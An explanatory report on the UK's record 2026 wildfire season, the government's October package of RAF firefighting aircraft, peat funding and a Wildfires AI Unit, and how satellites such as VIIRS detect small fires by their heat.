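# The UK's 2026 plan to fight wildfires with AI, satellites and military aircraft

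## Why did wildfires become a national problem for the UK in 2026, and who fights them?

A wildfire is an uncontrolled fire in vegetation such as moorland, heath, grass, crops or forest. Most wildfires in the United Kingdom are small, but in the summer of 2026, the hottest on record, wildfires destroyed 19 homes in Stourbridge, a town in the English Midlands, and burned thousands of hectares of countryside. Fire services asked for more help than the rest of the country could send. On 22 October 2026 the government responded with measures that included a Wildfires AI Unit in its crisis centre and firefighting equipment for Royal Air Force (RAF) helicopters and transport planes.

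### What burns, and who lights it

Forest fires like those in the Mediterranean or California are a small part of Britain's wildfire problem. The Forestry Commission's *Wildfire statistics for England*, which covers the twelve years up to 2021, found wildfires on every type of land, including grassland, mountain, heath, bog, built-up areas and gardens. Only 14% were in woodland. The largest areas burned in April, June and July. In spring, the previous year's dead grass, bracken and heather lie dry on the hills before new growth comes through. In summer, a long drought can also dry out living plants, and ripe crops become fuel.

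Much of the upland moor grows on peat, the half-rotted remains of plants that have built up in waterlogged ground over thousands of years. Wet peat hardly burns, but peat dried by drainage or drought can smoulder, burning slowly and without flame, on very little oxygen, under an insulating layer of soil. The fire can creep sideways and downwards for days or weeks, then break out again some way from where crews thought they had finished. Water tends to run off the dry surface or soak only the top layer, so firefighters have to dig out the burning pockets, flood the ground, or cut a trench down to wet peat or mineral soil. Sometimes only prolonged rain puts the fire out. A peat fire therefore ties up crews long after the visible flames have gone. The conservation agency Natural England says in *Fighting fire with nature* (2026) that restoring bogs makes it harder for fire to spread, because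 the peatland holds more water.

People cause almost all UK wildfires, by accident or on purpose, according to the House of Lords Library's *Wildfires* (2025). The number of accidents is less certain. *Wildfires in summer 2026* (2026), a Senedd Research briefing for the Welsh Parliament, cites evidence from England and Scotland that most fires are started deliberately, but Wales has no detailed public data on this. The briefing also cites a 2011 study that found wildfires were disproportionately likely in the most deprived parts of the south Wales Valleys, probably because of deliberate fire-setting. Accidents can do just as much harm. In August 2026 a van caught fire beside the A31 road, and the flames spread into the New Forest national park and destroyed ancient trees and rare heathland, as Speare-Cole reports in *England enters the pyrocene* (2026). Because people cause most wildfires,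 warnings and bans might prevent some of them, and the UK government tried both in August 2026.

### The 2026 season

The UK's mean temperature from June to August was 16.5°C, the highest in records going back to 1884 and 0.4°C above the record set a year earlier, according to the Met Office's *Summer 2026 provisionally hottest on record for the UK* (2026). England had its driest July on record, and its summer rainfall was 64% of the recent average.

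Monthly wildfire counts suggest that dryness mattered at least as much as heat. The counts, which cover England and Wales, come from *Fire Chiefs warn of sustained wildfire pressures as drought spreads* (2026), published by the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), the professional body for the UK's fire services. Services attended 260 wildfires in March and April, when fires usually increase. They attended only 17 in June, even though it was the UK's second warmest June on record. In July, which was dry, they attended 458, the most the NFCC had ever recorded in a month. By 30 July, the year's total had reached 716, the same as for 2021, 2023 and 2024 combined, according to the NFCC's *Wildfires are placing growing pressure on firefighters and emergency response* (2026).

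Those totals leave out Scotland, where the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service began fighting a large fire at Nethy Bridge, near Aviemore in the Cairngorms, in mid-July. It was still there a week later, using helicopters to drop water on the flames, the Morning Star reported in *FBU Scotland slams First Minister's 'empty plaudits' after decade of cuts* (2026). *Wildfires* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee, describes thousands of hectares scorched across the Cairngorms, Staffordshire and Suffolk. Britain was therefore already fighting wildfires from the air before ministers announced in October that RAF aircraft would do it.

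The worst day was Thursday 13 August, during the summer's fifth heatwave. Temperatures reached 38.1°C in London and 38°C at Pershore in central England. At Stourbridge, two fires covered more than 500 acres (about 200 hectares) and destroyed the 19 homes. Adelaja and Makori (2026), in *Wildfires in Britain hit record levels after homes burn in intense heat*, spoke to a resident who fled with his family after seeing the trees along the railway line explode in flames. Hundreds of people across central England had to leave their homes, and a major motorway closed for a time.

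Phil Garrigan, who chairs the NFCC, told the two reporters that services had declared 11 major incidents in 24 hours. A service formally declares a major incident when an emergency is more than it can manage in its normal work and needs special arrangements among several public bodies. Garrigan said requests for support had "probably outstripped the capability of the UK fire and rescue service". This is the best single piece of evidence that wildfire had become a national problem, because the UK's system for large fires depends on services lending each other crews they don't need at home.

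The next day the government sent an emergency alert to mobile phones, warning of very high wildfire risk and discouraging barbecues, campfires and fireworks. The alert system uses phone masts to send a message with a loud tone to every compatible phone in an area, without needing a list of numbers. Wildfire Today's *UK wildfire season 2026 underscores importance of new framework* describes the alert as the government's largest use of the system. The government also temporarily banned the sale of disposable barbecues.

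By the Monday, fire chiefs were reporting fewer incidents and thanking the public for heeding the phone alert (NFCC, *Wildfire Update*, 2026). The alert may well have helped, but the hottest day of the year had just passed, so the fall in incidents alone doesn't show how much the alert contributed.

### Where "130 times more likely" comes from

When the government announced its October package, it repeated a Met Office finding that climate change had made the summer's extreme heat around 130 times more likely. That figure is the probability of such heat with greenhouse gas emissions divided by the probability without them. Both probabilities come from computer simulations, since nobody can observe a Britain without those emissions.

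The scientists take two large sets of climate simulations, one of the present climate and one without the human influence on greenhouse gas concentrations. In each set, they estimate the chance that the UK's mean summer temperature would reach or exceed the one just measured. The Met Office did the same for the previous record summer, 2025, using climate models from research centres around the world.

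For 2026 the answers were:

- in today's climate, a summer this warm comes about once in 9 years, a yearly chance of about 0.11
- in the climate without human influence, it comes about once in 1,148 years, a yearly chance of about 0.0009

Dividing the first chance by the second gives roughly 128, which the Met Office rounds to 130.

The 1,148-year figure is the weak part of this calculation. A summer that rare hardly ever appears in simulations of a natural climate, so the estimate rests on the extreme end of the data, where the Met Office warns of large uncertainty. If the true natural frequency were once in 500 years, the ratio would fall to about 56, and at once in 2,000 years it would rise to about 220. An earlier Met Office study on 2022 gives an idea of the usual spread, with a best estimate of 122 and a range from 34 to 153. Almost all of that range came from uncertainty about the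 natural climate, because the present-day return time was far more certain, at between 2.7 and 3 years.

So "130" is best read as "far more likely, probably by a factor of tens or more". The estimate of once in about nine years is more reliable and more useful for planning fire cover. That is the frequency in the present climate, and the Met Office expects summers to keep getting hotter.

The Met Office's ratio of 130 concerns the average temperature of a season over the whole country, but a wildfire also needs dry fuel and somebody to light it. Senedd Research cites the most relevant projection, that the number of days with very high wildfire danger will double by 2050 compared with 1981 to 2010. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the doubling describes ordinary years and the ratio describes one extreme.

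### Two counts and two record years

Two figures for the number of fires in 2026 circulated in October. They come from separate counts and are similar only by coincidence. ShootingUK's *Record 2026 wildfires* (2026) gave 1,350 for England and Wales, an all-time high. Speare-Cole gave 1,354 for England alone, the second-highest on record after 1,592 in 2022. Because the counts are separate, the different rankings do not mean that either source got the record wrong.

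The figure for England comes from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which oversees fire services there. Its official release, *Provisional wildfire statistics for England, 2010 to 2026* (2026), covers April 2010 to 31 August 2026 and includes any outdoor fire that burned more than 1,000 square metres, about a seventh of a football pitch. The figure for England and Wales is consistent with the NFCC's running total, which was 1,132 on 16 August. The EFRA Committee also put the England and Wales figure at over 1,300 on 21 October. The NFCC counts a fire if it meets any one of five conditions, which cover area, flame length, crews, time and threat.

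| | MHCLG | NFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Area | England | England and Wales |
| What counts as a wildfire | More than 1,000 m² burned | Any one of: at least 10,000 m² (one hectare); sustained flames over 1.5 m; at least four fire engines or similar resources; at least six hours' work; a serious threat to life, environment, property or infrastructure |
| 2022 | 1,592 | 994 |
| 2025 | 987 | 1,017 |
| 2026 | 1,354 by 31 August | 1,132 by 16 August, about 1,350 by 21 October |
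| Highest year | 2022 | 2026 |

The ministry's area threshold is a tenth of the NFCC's, so the ministry counts many small fires that the NFCC leaves out. But the NFCC can also count fires that are too small for the ministry, such as 500 square metres of burning grass behind a terrace of houses, because they threaten homes.

The ministry's count also can't be converted into that of the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC). In 2022 the ministry counted about 600 more fires in England than the NFCC counted in England and Wales together, but in 2025 it counted 30 fewer. Different definitions would produce a gap, but they don't obviously explain why it reversed. More fires in Wales in 2025 could explain some of the change, as could fuller reporting to the national system from which the NFCC takes its data, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

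Both claims about the record are correct for their own data series. The ministry's table is better for comparing 2026 with the past because it applies one definition back to 2010, whereas the annual totals in the NFCC's release begin in 2021. The table shows that 2026 was extreme but not unprecedented. England never had more than 721 wildfires in a year before 2018, then had 1,157 that year, 1,592 in 2022 and 1,354 in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure is provisional and may rise as late records arrive. It would take another 239 fires to pass the 2022 total, which Speare-Cole thought unlikely in the cooler, wetter end of the year. The NFCC's count is better for judging the strain on crews because several of its conditions for counting a fire concern effort and danger.

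The ranking changes again when years are compared by area burned. By 1 September fires had burned 28,299 hectares across the UK, the second-highest total on record, according to Senedd Research, which calls 2025 the most severe year. Counts with no size threshold are much higher. Simpson (2025), in *Fire crews tackle more than 27,000 wildfires in England*, reported nearly 27,000 grassland, woodland and crop fires in England in the spring and summer of 2025, a year for which the ministry lists 987 wildfires. Scotland uses the 1,000 square metre threshold but also requires the fire to be large and uncontrolled, according to NFCC (2026). At a hearing in the UK Parliament, an MP asked Rob Gazzard of the Forestry Commission how anyone can gather data when organisations and nations define "wildfire" differently. The definition also matters for the AI unit, because any claim that it finds wildfires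 faster will depend on which fires it has to find.

### Who sends the crews

The authorities usually learn of a wildfire from a 999 call. The fire service's control room takes the call and sends the nearest engines. If they are not enough, the service calls in more of its own crews, then asks neighbouring services for help under mutual aid agreements, and national coordinators look for specialist teams and vehicles further away. English crews went to several Welsh fires in 2026 through these arrangements.

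The services that run those crews differ by nation. England has local fire and rescue services, Wales has three overseen by the Welsh Government, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have one national service each. Fire policy is devolved, so ministers in London decide on funding and standards for England only, and an English scheme for new teams or protective clothing does not apply to firefighters in the other nations. When an emergency is large enough, the governments meet through COBR, the UK government's system for managing national emergencies. The First Minister of Wales attended a COBR meeting on the fires in August.

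Within England, responsibility is also divided by task. Fire services put fires out, while farmers, estates, conservation bodies and the Forestry Commission look after the land that burns. The department for the environment sets much of the policy for that land, and the Met Office forecasts the weather. Meg Dolman, a researcher on community wildfire resilience writing for Wildfire Today, points out that England has no single agency responsible for wildfire and no active national programme to prepare for it. In its inquiry, the EFRA Committee found severe weaknesses in preparation and response, and it called for a national strategy.

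A single agency would not by itself have put more engines in Stourbridge. Fire services also have good reasons to stay local, since most of their work is not wildfire and they know their own roads and water supplies. The case for a national body is stronger for resources that no local service has reason to buy alone, such as aircraft or a satellite monitoring desk. One county may not need these for years, and then six may need them at once. In October the government promised England's first Wildfire Action Plan, but it did not promise a national agency.

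### How the armed forces come in

The armed forces have no standing duty to fight wildfires. They help when a civilian body asks, through a process called Military Aid to the Civil Authorities (MACA). South Wales Fire and Rescue Service received military help in August 2026. The new aircraft will also be ready "when requested", according to the government release *Military planes and helicopters to fight wildfires from the sky* (MHCLG, 2026). *UK Plans Permanent Military Air Support for Wildfires Across Four Nations* (EconoTimes, 2026) identifies MACA as the route for fire services in all four nations.

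The Ministry of Defence's general rules for MACA predate the 2026 season. Under them a request goes through these steps:

1. **The request.** The fire service or another civil authority asks, usually after talking to a military liaison officer for its region. The government department responsible for the emergency, or the devolved government, takes the request to the Ministry of Defence.
2. **The test.** The need must be definite and the task clear. The authority must have ruled out other options, including mutual aid and private contractors. It must also either lack the capability, where expecting it to build one would be unreasonable, or have too little of it available in time.
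3. **The decision.** A defence minister normally approves the request. Where life is in immediate danger, a local commander can act without waiting.
4. **The bill.** The authority that asked normally pays, because the defence budget does not cover this work. The ministry can reduce the charge, and it waives the cost where life is at imminent risk.

A fire service might have met the test for military help in 2026. Natural Resources Wales, the Welsh environment agency, told the EFRA Committee that when large fires broke out in the north and south of the country, the aircraft it could call on under contract were already committed to other work, EconoTimes reports. With contractors busy and neighbouring services stretched, the military was the only remaining option.

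The process suits a fire that has already burned for days, like the one at Nethy Bridge, much better than a fast grass fire on the edge of a town. Because the armed forces are a last resort, somebody must first establish that all other options have run out, and a fire like Stourbridge's can reach houses within hours. Liaison officers can shorten the delay by preparing requests in advance, and the exception for immediate danger to life removes some of it. If fire services have to pay for flights, they could also hesitate to request one for a moorland fire that threatens nobody. Officials disclosed no budget for the aircraft in October, so it is still unclear whether a service that requests a Chinook would be charged.

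## What did the government announce, and what did it leave unsaid?

The government published its wildfire package at 10.30pm on Thursday 22 October 2026, the night before Prime Minister Andy Burnham hosted a wildfire summit. MHCLG, the Ministry of Defence and 10 Downing Street issued the release together. They wrote it for the next morning's news, so they called the summit "today's", which may be why some later coverage confuses the dates.

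The package had nine parts. In the table, "funded" means the government named a sum, and "promised" means it made a commitment without naming one.

| Measure | Where it applies | Status on 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting equipment for RAF Chinooks and A400Ms | All four nations | Promised |
| More specialist wildfire teams, and lighter protective clothing | England | Funded, up to £45 million |
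| Restoring dried-out peatland | England | Funded, £25 million |
| Help for farmers to fireproof their land | Nation not named, presumably England | Promised |
| Tougher local restrictions or product bans | Nation not named | Under consideration |
| Better wildfire forecasts from the Met Office | Nation not named | Promised |
| A Wildfire Action Plan | England | Promised |
| A Wildfires AI Unit | Part of the UK government, coverage not stated | Promised |
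| Closer work with the devolved governments | All four nations | Promised |

The government gave funding figures for clothing, crews and bogs, but not for the aircraft and the AI unit, which drew much of the press attention.

### The money

The larger sum, up to £45 million, pays for extra specialist teams and for clothing designed for wildfires. Firefighters' current kit is meant mainly for burning buildings, where they don't wear it for long, but a crew on a moor may be out for most of a hot day. The new clothing is lighter and more breathable, so firefighters can keep it on for longer.

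The £45 million is a maximum for the teams and the clothing combined, so it's hard to tell how much of either it will buy. An even split among England's more than 40 fire and rescue services would give each about £1 million. The government probably plans a less even split, because it had already begun to place specialist teams where it thought the risk was highest.

That programme dates from June. *Government strengthens wildfire resilience heading into summer* (2026) describes teams based in key areas of England, ready to travel to fires elsewhere and take pressure off local services. Their training covered tactical burning, in which firefighters burn vegetation in a wildfire's path so that the fire runs out of fuel. Some went to South Africa and Poland to learn from crews there. The October money therefore expands a scheme that existed before the worst of the summer.

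It is less clear whether the money is new. In August, MHCLG's *Wildfires how can you stay safe and protect the countryside* (2026) had already described an investment of nearly £100 million in national resilience, covering floods as well as wildfires, and called it the biggest such upgrade in almost twenty years. If the £45 million is part of that sum, fire services gained less in October than the announcement suggested. The answer also matters to the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They normally get a share through the Barnett formula when the Treasury gives a UK department new money for a devolved service, but they get nothing extra when a department moves money it already has.

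The other £25 million is for peat. The government wants restored bogs to act as natural firebreaks, stretches of land that a fire can't easily cross. Natural England is due to run the grants from April 2027 to April 2029, EconoTimes reports. Spring fires usually start in March, before the scheme opens, and a drained bog takes more than a few weeks to refill, so the peat money is a long-term investment that will do very little for the summer of 2027.

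Together the two sums come to at most £70 million, all of it for England.

### Promises without a price

The aircraft are the biggest change of policy in the package. In late May an MP asked the Ministry of Defence whether it had considered giving the RAF a national firefighting role. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, replied in June that fire services were not the ministry's responsibility and that it would consider any military support under MACA, the process for civilian requests (Parallel Parliament, *Military Aid*, 2026). On 8 September the ministry went further and said it had no plans to adapt the A400M fleet or to buy water-bombing helicopters or equipment, according to EconoTimes. Just over six weeks later it promised to equip A400Ms and Chinooks for firefighting.

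The speed of the decision might explain why the announcement gave no cost or fleet size. Aviation Week's *RAF A400Ms And Chinooks To Be Equipped For Aerial Firefighting* describes the aim as a permanent domestic capability, but the government promised only to equip the RAF's existing aircraft types for use on request, not to keep aircraft solely for firefighting. Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, gave the protection of military training areas as another reason for the equipment. ShootingUK's *RAF aerial firefighting ready for 2027 fires* (2026) reports that in November ministers said the A400M equipment would be available for the 2027 season but declined to say how many sets they were buying.

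Farmers will get financial help to dig ponds and to clear burnable material in high-risk areas. A pond can act as a firebreak and supply water to fire crews. The government did not say how much money it would provide or which UK nations the scheme would cover, but farm support is devolved, so it presumably applies only to England.

The possible restrictions are the least definite part of the package. The government said it would "look at" tougher local restrictions or product bans when the risk is high. It had already gone further in August, when it temporarily banned the sale of disposable barbecues across an area much larger than one locality. The caution is odd because people start almost all UK wildfires, and this is the only measure in the package that tries to prevent them, apart from some public awareness work with the Met Office. A ban on barbecues does nothing about arson or burning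 vans, and a local ban is hard to enforce if the next town still sells them. But a ban costs the government little and can take effect within days, unlike the measures on peat and aircraft.

The work with the Met Office is meant to improve forecasts of wildfires and their risks, so that the public is more aware of the danger and more fires are prevented. The government did not say how the forecasts people see would change.

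England's Wildfire Action Plan is to cover prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. Members of Parliament had been asking for a similar plan for months. In March a member of the House of Lords asked when the government would publish a wildfire strategy and action plan. Baroness Taylor of Stevenage answered in April that MHCLG and Defra, the environment department, were working with partners to strengthen their collective approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fires* (2026). In later written evidence to a committee of MPs, Defra described new arrangements with clear leadership, agreed roles and reporting lines, and short projects on priority issues. Those issues include all four headings of the October plan, so civil servants had probably started work on its contents before ministers announced it.

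The plan is important because it is the natural place to settle questions that the rest of the package leaves open, such as who requests an aircraft, who pays for it and who acts on a warning from the AI unit. But it was only one of four bullet points near the end of the release, and on 22 October the government did not say when it would be published.

### How the package compares with what MPs had asked for

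A day earlier, the EFRA Committee had published its own list of what the government should do before the following spring. The two lists overlap a good deal:

- The committee wanted new aircraft and specialist capability, and the government promised both.
- It wanted a national strategy. The government offered an action plan for England, with closer cooperation between the four governments.
- It wanted national, temporary restrictions on disposable barbecues. The government said it would look at local restrictions or product bans.
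- It wanted wildfire risk shown in weather forecasts and apps. The government promised work with the Met Office, which could lead to that.
- It wanted a review of the rules on controlled burning, which land managers use to reduce fuel. The measures announced in October did not include one.

The committee's headline recommendations did not include an AI unit. It may still be a good idea, since MPs on an environment committee are not the obvious people to think of one. But the government can't use the committee's inquiry to justify the unit, as it can for the aircraft. It would have to make the case itself, and so far it has done so in only a sentence or two.

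The committee also asked for a detailed implementation plan by January 2027, EconoTimes reports. The two publications were only a day apart, so the October package can't have been a considered reply to the committee.

### The summit at Aintree

The summit took place on Friday 23 October. A Reuters photograph in Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) shows Burnham with fire and rescue staff at the National Resilience Centre of Excellence in Aintree, on the edge of Liverpool. The accompanying report by the news agency AFP also places the meeting in Liverpool, and ShootingUK's *Wildfire summit* (2026) gives Aintree. TechRadar's *The UK wants to combine AI with satellites and military aircraft* places it, almost certainly wrongly, at the National Situation Centre, the data centre for government emergencies where the AI unit will sit. TechRadar's article is also a poor guide to the date, because it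 is dated 5 November but describes the summit as still to come "on Friday".

The Aintree site and the AI unit are easy to confuse because of their names. The Aintree site is a training centre for the fire service. The AI unit, which the government has also called a "centre of excellence", is separate and belongs to central government.

Burnham met fire chiefs, local leaders and experts there. The businesses attending included Airbus, Google and VodafoneThree. Forces News' *RAF's Chinooks and A400M aircraft to be used to help fight wildfires* (2026) reports that they were there to show what technology could do, from satellite monitoring and early warning to mobile connections and aircraft. Airbus builds the A400M, so it had a commercial interest in whether Britain used that plane against fires. The government did not say that any of the three companies had a contract or a place in the AI unit.

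The government had announced its measures the night before the summit, and Gulf Times describes Burnham telling the meeting about them. Gulf Times mentions no joint statement and no new commitment by the companies or the fire chiefs. Burnham also used the day to promote "Be Ready", a three-year campaign encouraging households to keep three days of water and food, a radio and some cash for any kind of emergency. The summit seems to have been mainly for presenting decisions and hearing from suppliers. The government left any bargaining between the four nations to another meeting, which it said it would convene between UK and devolved ministers.

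### COBR and the National Situation Centre

COBR, which the press often writes as COBRA, stands for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, the rooms in Whitehall where ministers and officials meet in a national emergency. A Downing Street spokesperson called it "the government emergency committee" in STV News' *PM to chair emergency Cobra meeting amid ‘extreme heat’ warning and wildfires* (2026), but its membership changes with the emergency. The Prime Minister or another senior minister chairs it.

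In the week of the Stourbridge fires, Burnham chaired a COBR meeting on extreme heat, wildfires and drought. On 14 August the government followed it with the measures in *Emergency alert to be sent to England and Wales* (2026), including the phone alert, funding, military support and the barbecue ban. These measures give a fair idea of what COBR does. It handles decisions that need several departments or a minister's authority, while fire service commanders stay in charge of fighting the fires.

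The National Situation Centre exists to tell ministers in that room what is happening. The government announced it in March 2021, in a review of defence, security and foreign policy, after officials had struggled during the Covid-19 pandemic to collect basic figures from the many public bodies that held them. The centre is part of the Cabinet Office, and its staff turn data from departments, agencies and outside sources into maps, charts and briefings for people managing a crisis. In a bad week for wildfires, a useful briefing might show where fires are burning, the weather forecast, the homes and power lines nearby, and which crews are still available to send. It isn't clear how much of this information the centre already receives.

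The AI unit will join an office that mainly serves ministers and senior officials. Whether the unit can also help fire crews depends on the form it takes.

### The Wildfires AI Unit

The government described the unit in two ways in the same release, and they don't quite match. In the list of measures, MHCLG and the other departments said it would bring together "top universities, tech firms and government to spot and fight fires faster". Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, said the National Situation Centre, leading academic institutions and "our international partners" would form "a centre of excellence at the heart of government" to share best practice and strengthen national preparedness.

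The first description is of an operational service, while the second sounds much more like a research and advice centre. Haigh mentioned tracking and tackling wildfires only as something the UK is already good at. One unit could do both jobs, but they need different staff and different measures of success.

An operational service would have to complete a chain of steps while a fire is still small:

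1. It receives fresh data, such as satellite images, for the whole area it covers.
2. Software marks the places where something seems to be burning.
3. A person or a second system checks the mark, to avoid sending crews to a hot factory roof.
4. The unit passes the location to the right control room.
5. The control room decides whether to send an engine, perhaps after comparing the warning with its 999 calls.

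The unit would need staff at night and at weekends, and an agreement with every control room about who acts on which warnings. It would have no power to send crews itself, so its warnings would save time only if Whitehall passed them on to the control rooms. Its success could be measured by how many minutes before the first 999 call its warnings arrived.

A research and advice centre could work office hours. It might compare detection systems, run trials with a few fire services, or tell them which products are worth buying. This could be quite valuable, because dozens of services would otherwise each have to judge the same companies' claims. But the benefits would take longer to arrive and be harder to measure.

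A third possibility, which suits the unit's location better than the other two, is that it would help decide where to send the few spare teams and aircraft. On a day like 13 August, when requests for help exceeded the supply, that decision matters more than spotting one more fire. It depends on judging which fires are likely to reach homes, and a national office with good data could help with that. The phrase "fight fires faster" could include this work, but the government has not said that it is the unit's purpose.

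TechRadar reports that the unit will use satellite imagery. By early December 2026, no budget, staff numbers, start date, list of suppliers or rules on data had become public, and neither had the names of the universities and firms taking part. The government has put a price on another new AI project, a planned biosecurity laboratory that TechRadar says will cost £100 million. The lack of a figure for the wildfire unit might mean that it is small, that it will run on existing budgets, or that nobody had worked out the cost by October.

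The most important omission in the short run is the unit's start date. The A400M equipment is due for the 2027 season, but the unit has no target date. If it opened in autumn 2027, it would miss a whole fire season, which would matter little if its job is to give advice but much more if it is to detect fires.

The rules on data will matter more over time. Satellite pictures of a moor raise few privacy problems, but a unit that wanted to find fires sooner might also want 999 call records, camera footage or mobile phone locations, which concern identifiable people. Firms that join the unit could also gain access to public records of where and when fires broke out, which they need to train and sell detection software. The government could reasonably allow this in return for cheap access to the product, but it would have to set terms.

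Parliament has not yet obtained any of these details. Ministers answered questions about the aircraft in November, but no parliamentary answer or statement about the AI unit had been found by early December. The most relevant intervention was a general report on how the country prepares for emergencies, published on 16 November by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee and summarised in its *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a single national strategy, and regional coordination centres to connect national decisions with local delivery.

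The October package shows why it might want the first of these. Haigh spoke for the AI unit, Streeting for the aircraft, Angela Rayner as Communities Secretary for the fire services, and Dame Angela Eagle as Environment Secretary for the land. The regional centres could matter even more to the AI unit, since they might give it a way to get messages from Whitehall to the control rooms. But they would also add a step, and a direct message to the control room would be better for a grass fire on the edge of a town.

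## How do satellites detect a fire, and how small a fire can they see?

Satellites detect fires by their heat. The best freely available sensor can detect a patch of flame much smaller than a tennis court if the sky is clear and the satellite is overhead. Over Britain, the sky is often cloudy or no satellite is overhead, and in the one direct test in England, satellites missed most of the fires that crews attended. The Wildfires AI Unit will use satellite images, so it will face these limits whatever software it runs.

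### Why a small fire stands out

Everything gives off infrared radiation, and hotter things give off more of it, at shorter wavelengths. Ground at 27°C radiates most strongly at about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), in the thermal infrared. Flames and embers at around 530°C radiate most strongly at about 3.6 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A fire therefore stands out much more at 4 micrometres, where the ground is almost dark, than at 11 micrometres, where the fire is still brighter but the ground is bright too.

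A young fire is nearly always much smaller than a pixel, the patch of ground that a sensor measures as a single value. That value averages the fire with the ground around it, so a small fire shows up only if it is bright enough to shift the average.

Planck's law gives the brightness B of a perfect emitter at wavelength λ and temperature T:

B(λ, T) = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T is in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). With λ in micrometres, the exponent hc/λkT equals 14,388 / (λT).

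This calculation assumes a fire 10 metres by 10 metres, burning at 800 K on ground at 300 K. It ignores the atmosphere, sunlight and any unevenness in the ground.

1. A pixel 375 metres across covers 140,625 square metres. The fire covers 100 of them, or 0.07%.
2. At 4 micrometres the exponent is about 12.0 for the ground and 4.5 for the fire, which makes each square metre of fire about 1,817 times as bright as a square metre of ground.
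3. Compared with the same pixel without a fire, the signal is 0.99929 + (0.00071 × 1,817), or about 2.3.
4. Running Planck's law backwards turns that signal into a temperature of 322 K. The pixel looks 22 K warmer, although more than 99.9% of it hasn't warmed at all.
5. At 11 micrometres the fire is only about 19 times as bright as the ground, so the signal rises by a factor of 1.01 and the pixel looks less than 1 K warmer.

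The same fire almost disappears in a pixel 2 kilometres across:

| Pixel | Share on fire | Signal at 4 µm | Apparent warming at 4 µm | Signal at 11 µm | Apparent warming at 11 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 m | 0.07% | × 2.3 | 22 K | × 1.01 | 0.9 K |
| 2 km | 0.0025% | × 1.05 | 1 K | × 1.0004 | 0.03 K |

A ploughed field and a neighbouring grass field can easily differ by more than 1 K, so nobody could pick out this fire in the larger pixel. In a lecture on observing fires from space, Wooster (2025) says that how easily a sensor can detect a fire generally depends on the area of its pixels. In China, smaller pixels revealed farmers' crop-waste fires that an older sensor with 1-kilometre pixels had missed.

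### How an algorithm marks a hotspot

A dark roof or bare soil can reach 322 K (49°C) on a hot afternoon, so a reading that high does not prove that anything is burning. Sunlight reflecting off the ground also adds to the mid-infrared signal by day. Because a fixed threshold would produce many false alarms, the standard solution is to compare each pixel with the ground around it.

Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues (2014), in *The New VIIRS 375 m active fire detection data product*, describe how this works for VIIRS, an instrument on American polar-orbiting weather satellites. Its main fire channel is at 3.74 micrometres, where the fire in the example would look about 30 K warmer than the ground. The algorithm compares this channel with another at about 11 micrometres, in roughly these steps:

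1. It skips pixels covered by thick cloud.
2. By day, it picks out candidates that read above a threshold of 325 to 330 K in the fire channel, or at least 25 K higher there than at 11 micrometres. At night, when there is no sunlight to confuse matters, the limits drop to 295 K and 10 K.
3. Around each candidate it takes a window of 11 by 11 pixels, about 4 kilometres across. It leaves out cloud, water and other likely fires, then calculates the average and the typical spread of the rest. If too few usable pixels remain, the window grows, up to 31 by 31.
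4. By day, the gap between the two channels must exceed the neighbours' average gap by more than 10 K and by more than twice the typical spread. The reading in the fire channel must also exceed the neighbours' average by 3.5 times its own spread.
5. A last daytime filter rejects surfaces that reflect the sun straight at the sensor, such as metal roofs.

A pixel that passes counts as a hotspot. The test relies mostly on the difference between the channels, because a small fire is much warmer than its surroundings at only one of the two wavelengths, while a sunny slope is warmer at both.

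To check the night-time limit, Schroeder and colleagues used a bonfire that was burning near Rio de Janeiro when the satellite flew over at 1.23 am. The fire was 2.5 metres across and burned at about 1,000 K. It raised the satellite's reading by 10 K and passed all the night-time tests. They also added simulated fires to real satellite images. Nikonovas's *Vegetation phenology as a key driver for fire occurrence in the UK* cites that work for a 50% chance of detecting a fire at about 700°C if it covers about 40 square metres by day, or less than 10 at night.

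In *Observation operator and detection limits for MODIS and VIIRS Fire Radiative Power*, Sofiev and Kouznetsov (2026) used years of real detections to work out the heat output at which each instrument misses about half the fires. For VIIRS at night, the limit is about 0.5 megawatts. By day, their formula gives about 2.3 megawatts for ground directly below the satellite, almost exactly what the fire in the example would radiate. VIIRS would therefore have about an even chance of detecting it in the afternoon and a very good chance at night. MODIS, the older NASA instrument with 1-kilometre pixels, needs at least 3.7 megawatts, and as much as 40 by day at the edge of its view, so it would probably miss the fire.

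All these sizes refer to the area burning at one moment, which can be much less than the area already burnt. Grass burns as a thin moving line. A front 40 metres long and a metre deep has 40 square metres of flame, and a circle of burnt grass with a 40-metre perimeter covers only about 130 square metres. The housing ministry's count of wildfires includes only those of at least 1,000 square metres, so VIIRS is sensitive enough to detect many of them on a clear afternoon, if it passes while they are burning.

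### Fine detail or frequent images

VIIRS flies about 825 kilometres above the ground, which is why its pixels are small, but from there it covers only a strip of the Earth at a time. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, about 36,000 kilometres up. It can image Europe all day long, in much coarser detail. Three systems provide most of the free data for Britain:

| | Meteosat Third Generation | VIIRS | Sentinel-3 |
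|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Geostationary | Polar | Polar |
| Pixel over Britain | About 1.1 by 2.3 km | 375 m below the satellite, about 800 m at the edge of its view | About 1 km below the satellite, larger towards the edge |
| New image | Every 10 minutes | At least twice a day per satellite | Whole globe every 36 hours on average, more often at British latitudes |
| Delay before users get the data | Usually 20 minutes, at most 45 | Usually up to 3 hours | About 3 hours, or 60 to 90 minutes for central and southern Europe |

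The Meteosat timings come from *Release of MTG Fire Radiative Power product as demonstration* (2025) by LSA SAF, which processes land data for EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency. LSA SAF gives the pixel size as 1 kilometre, down from 3 kilometres in the previous generation, but only on the equator, directly below the satellite. The satellite views Britain at a slant, which stretches each pixel to about 2.3 kilometres from north to south.

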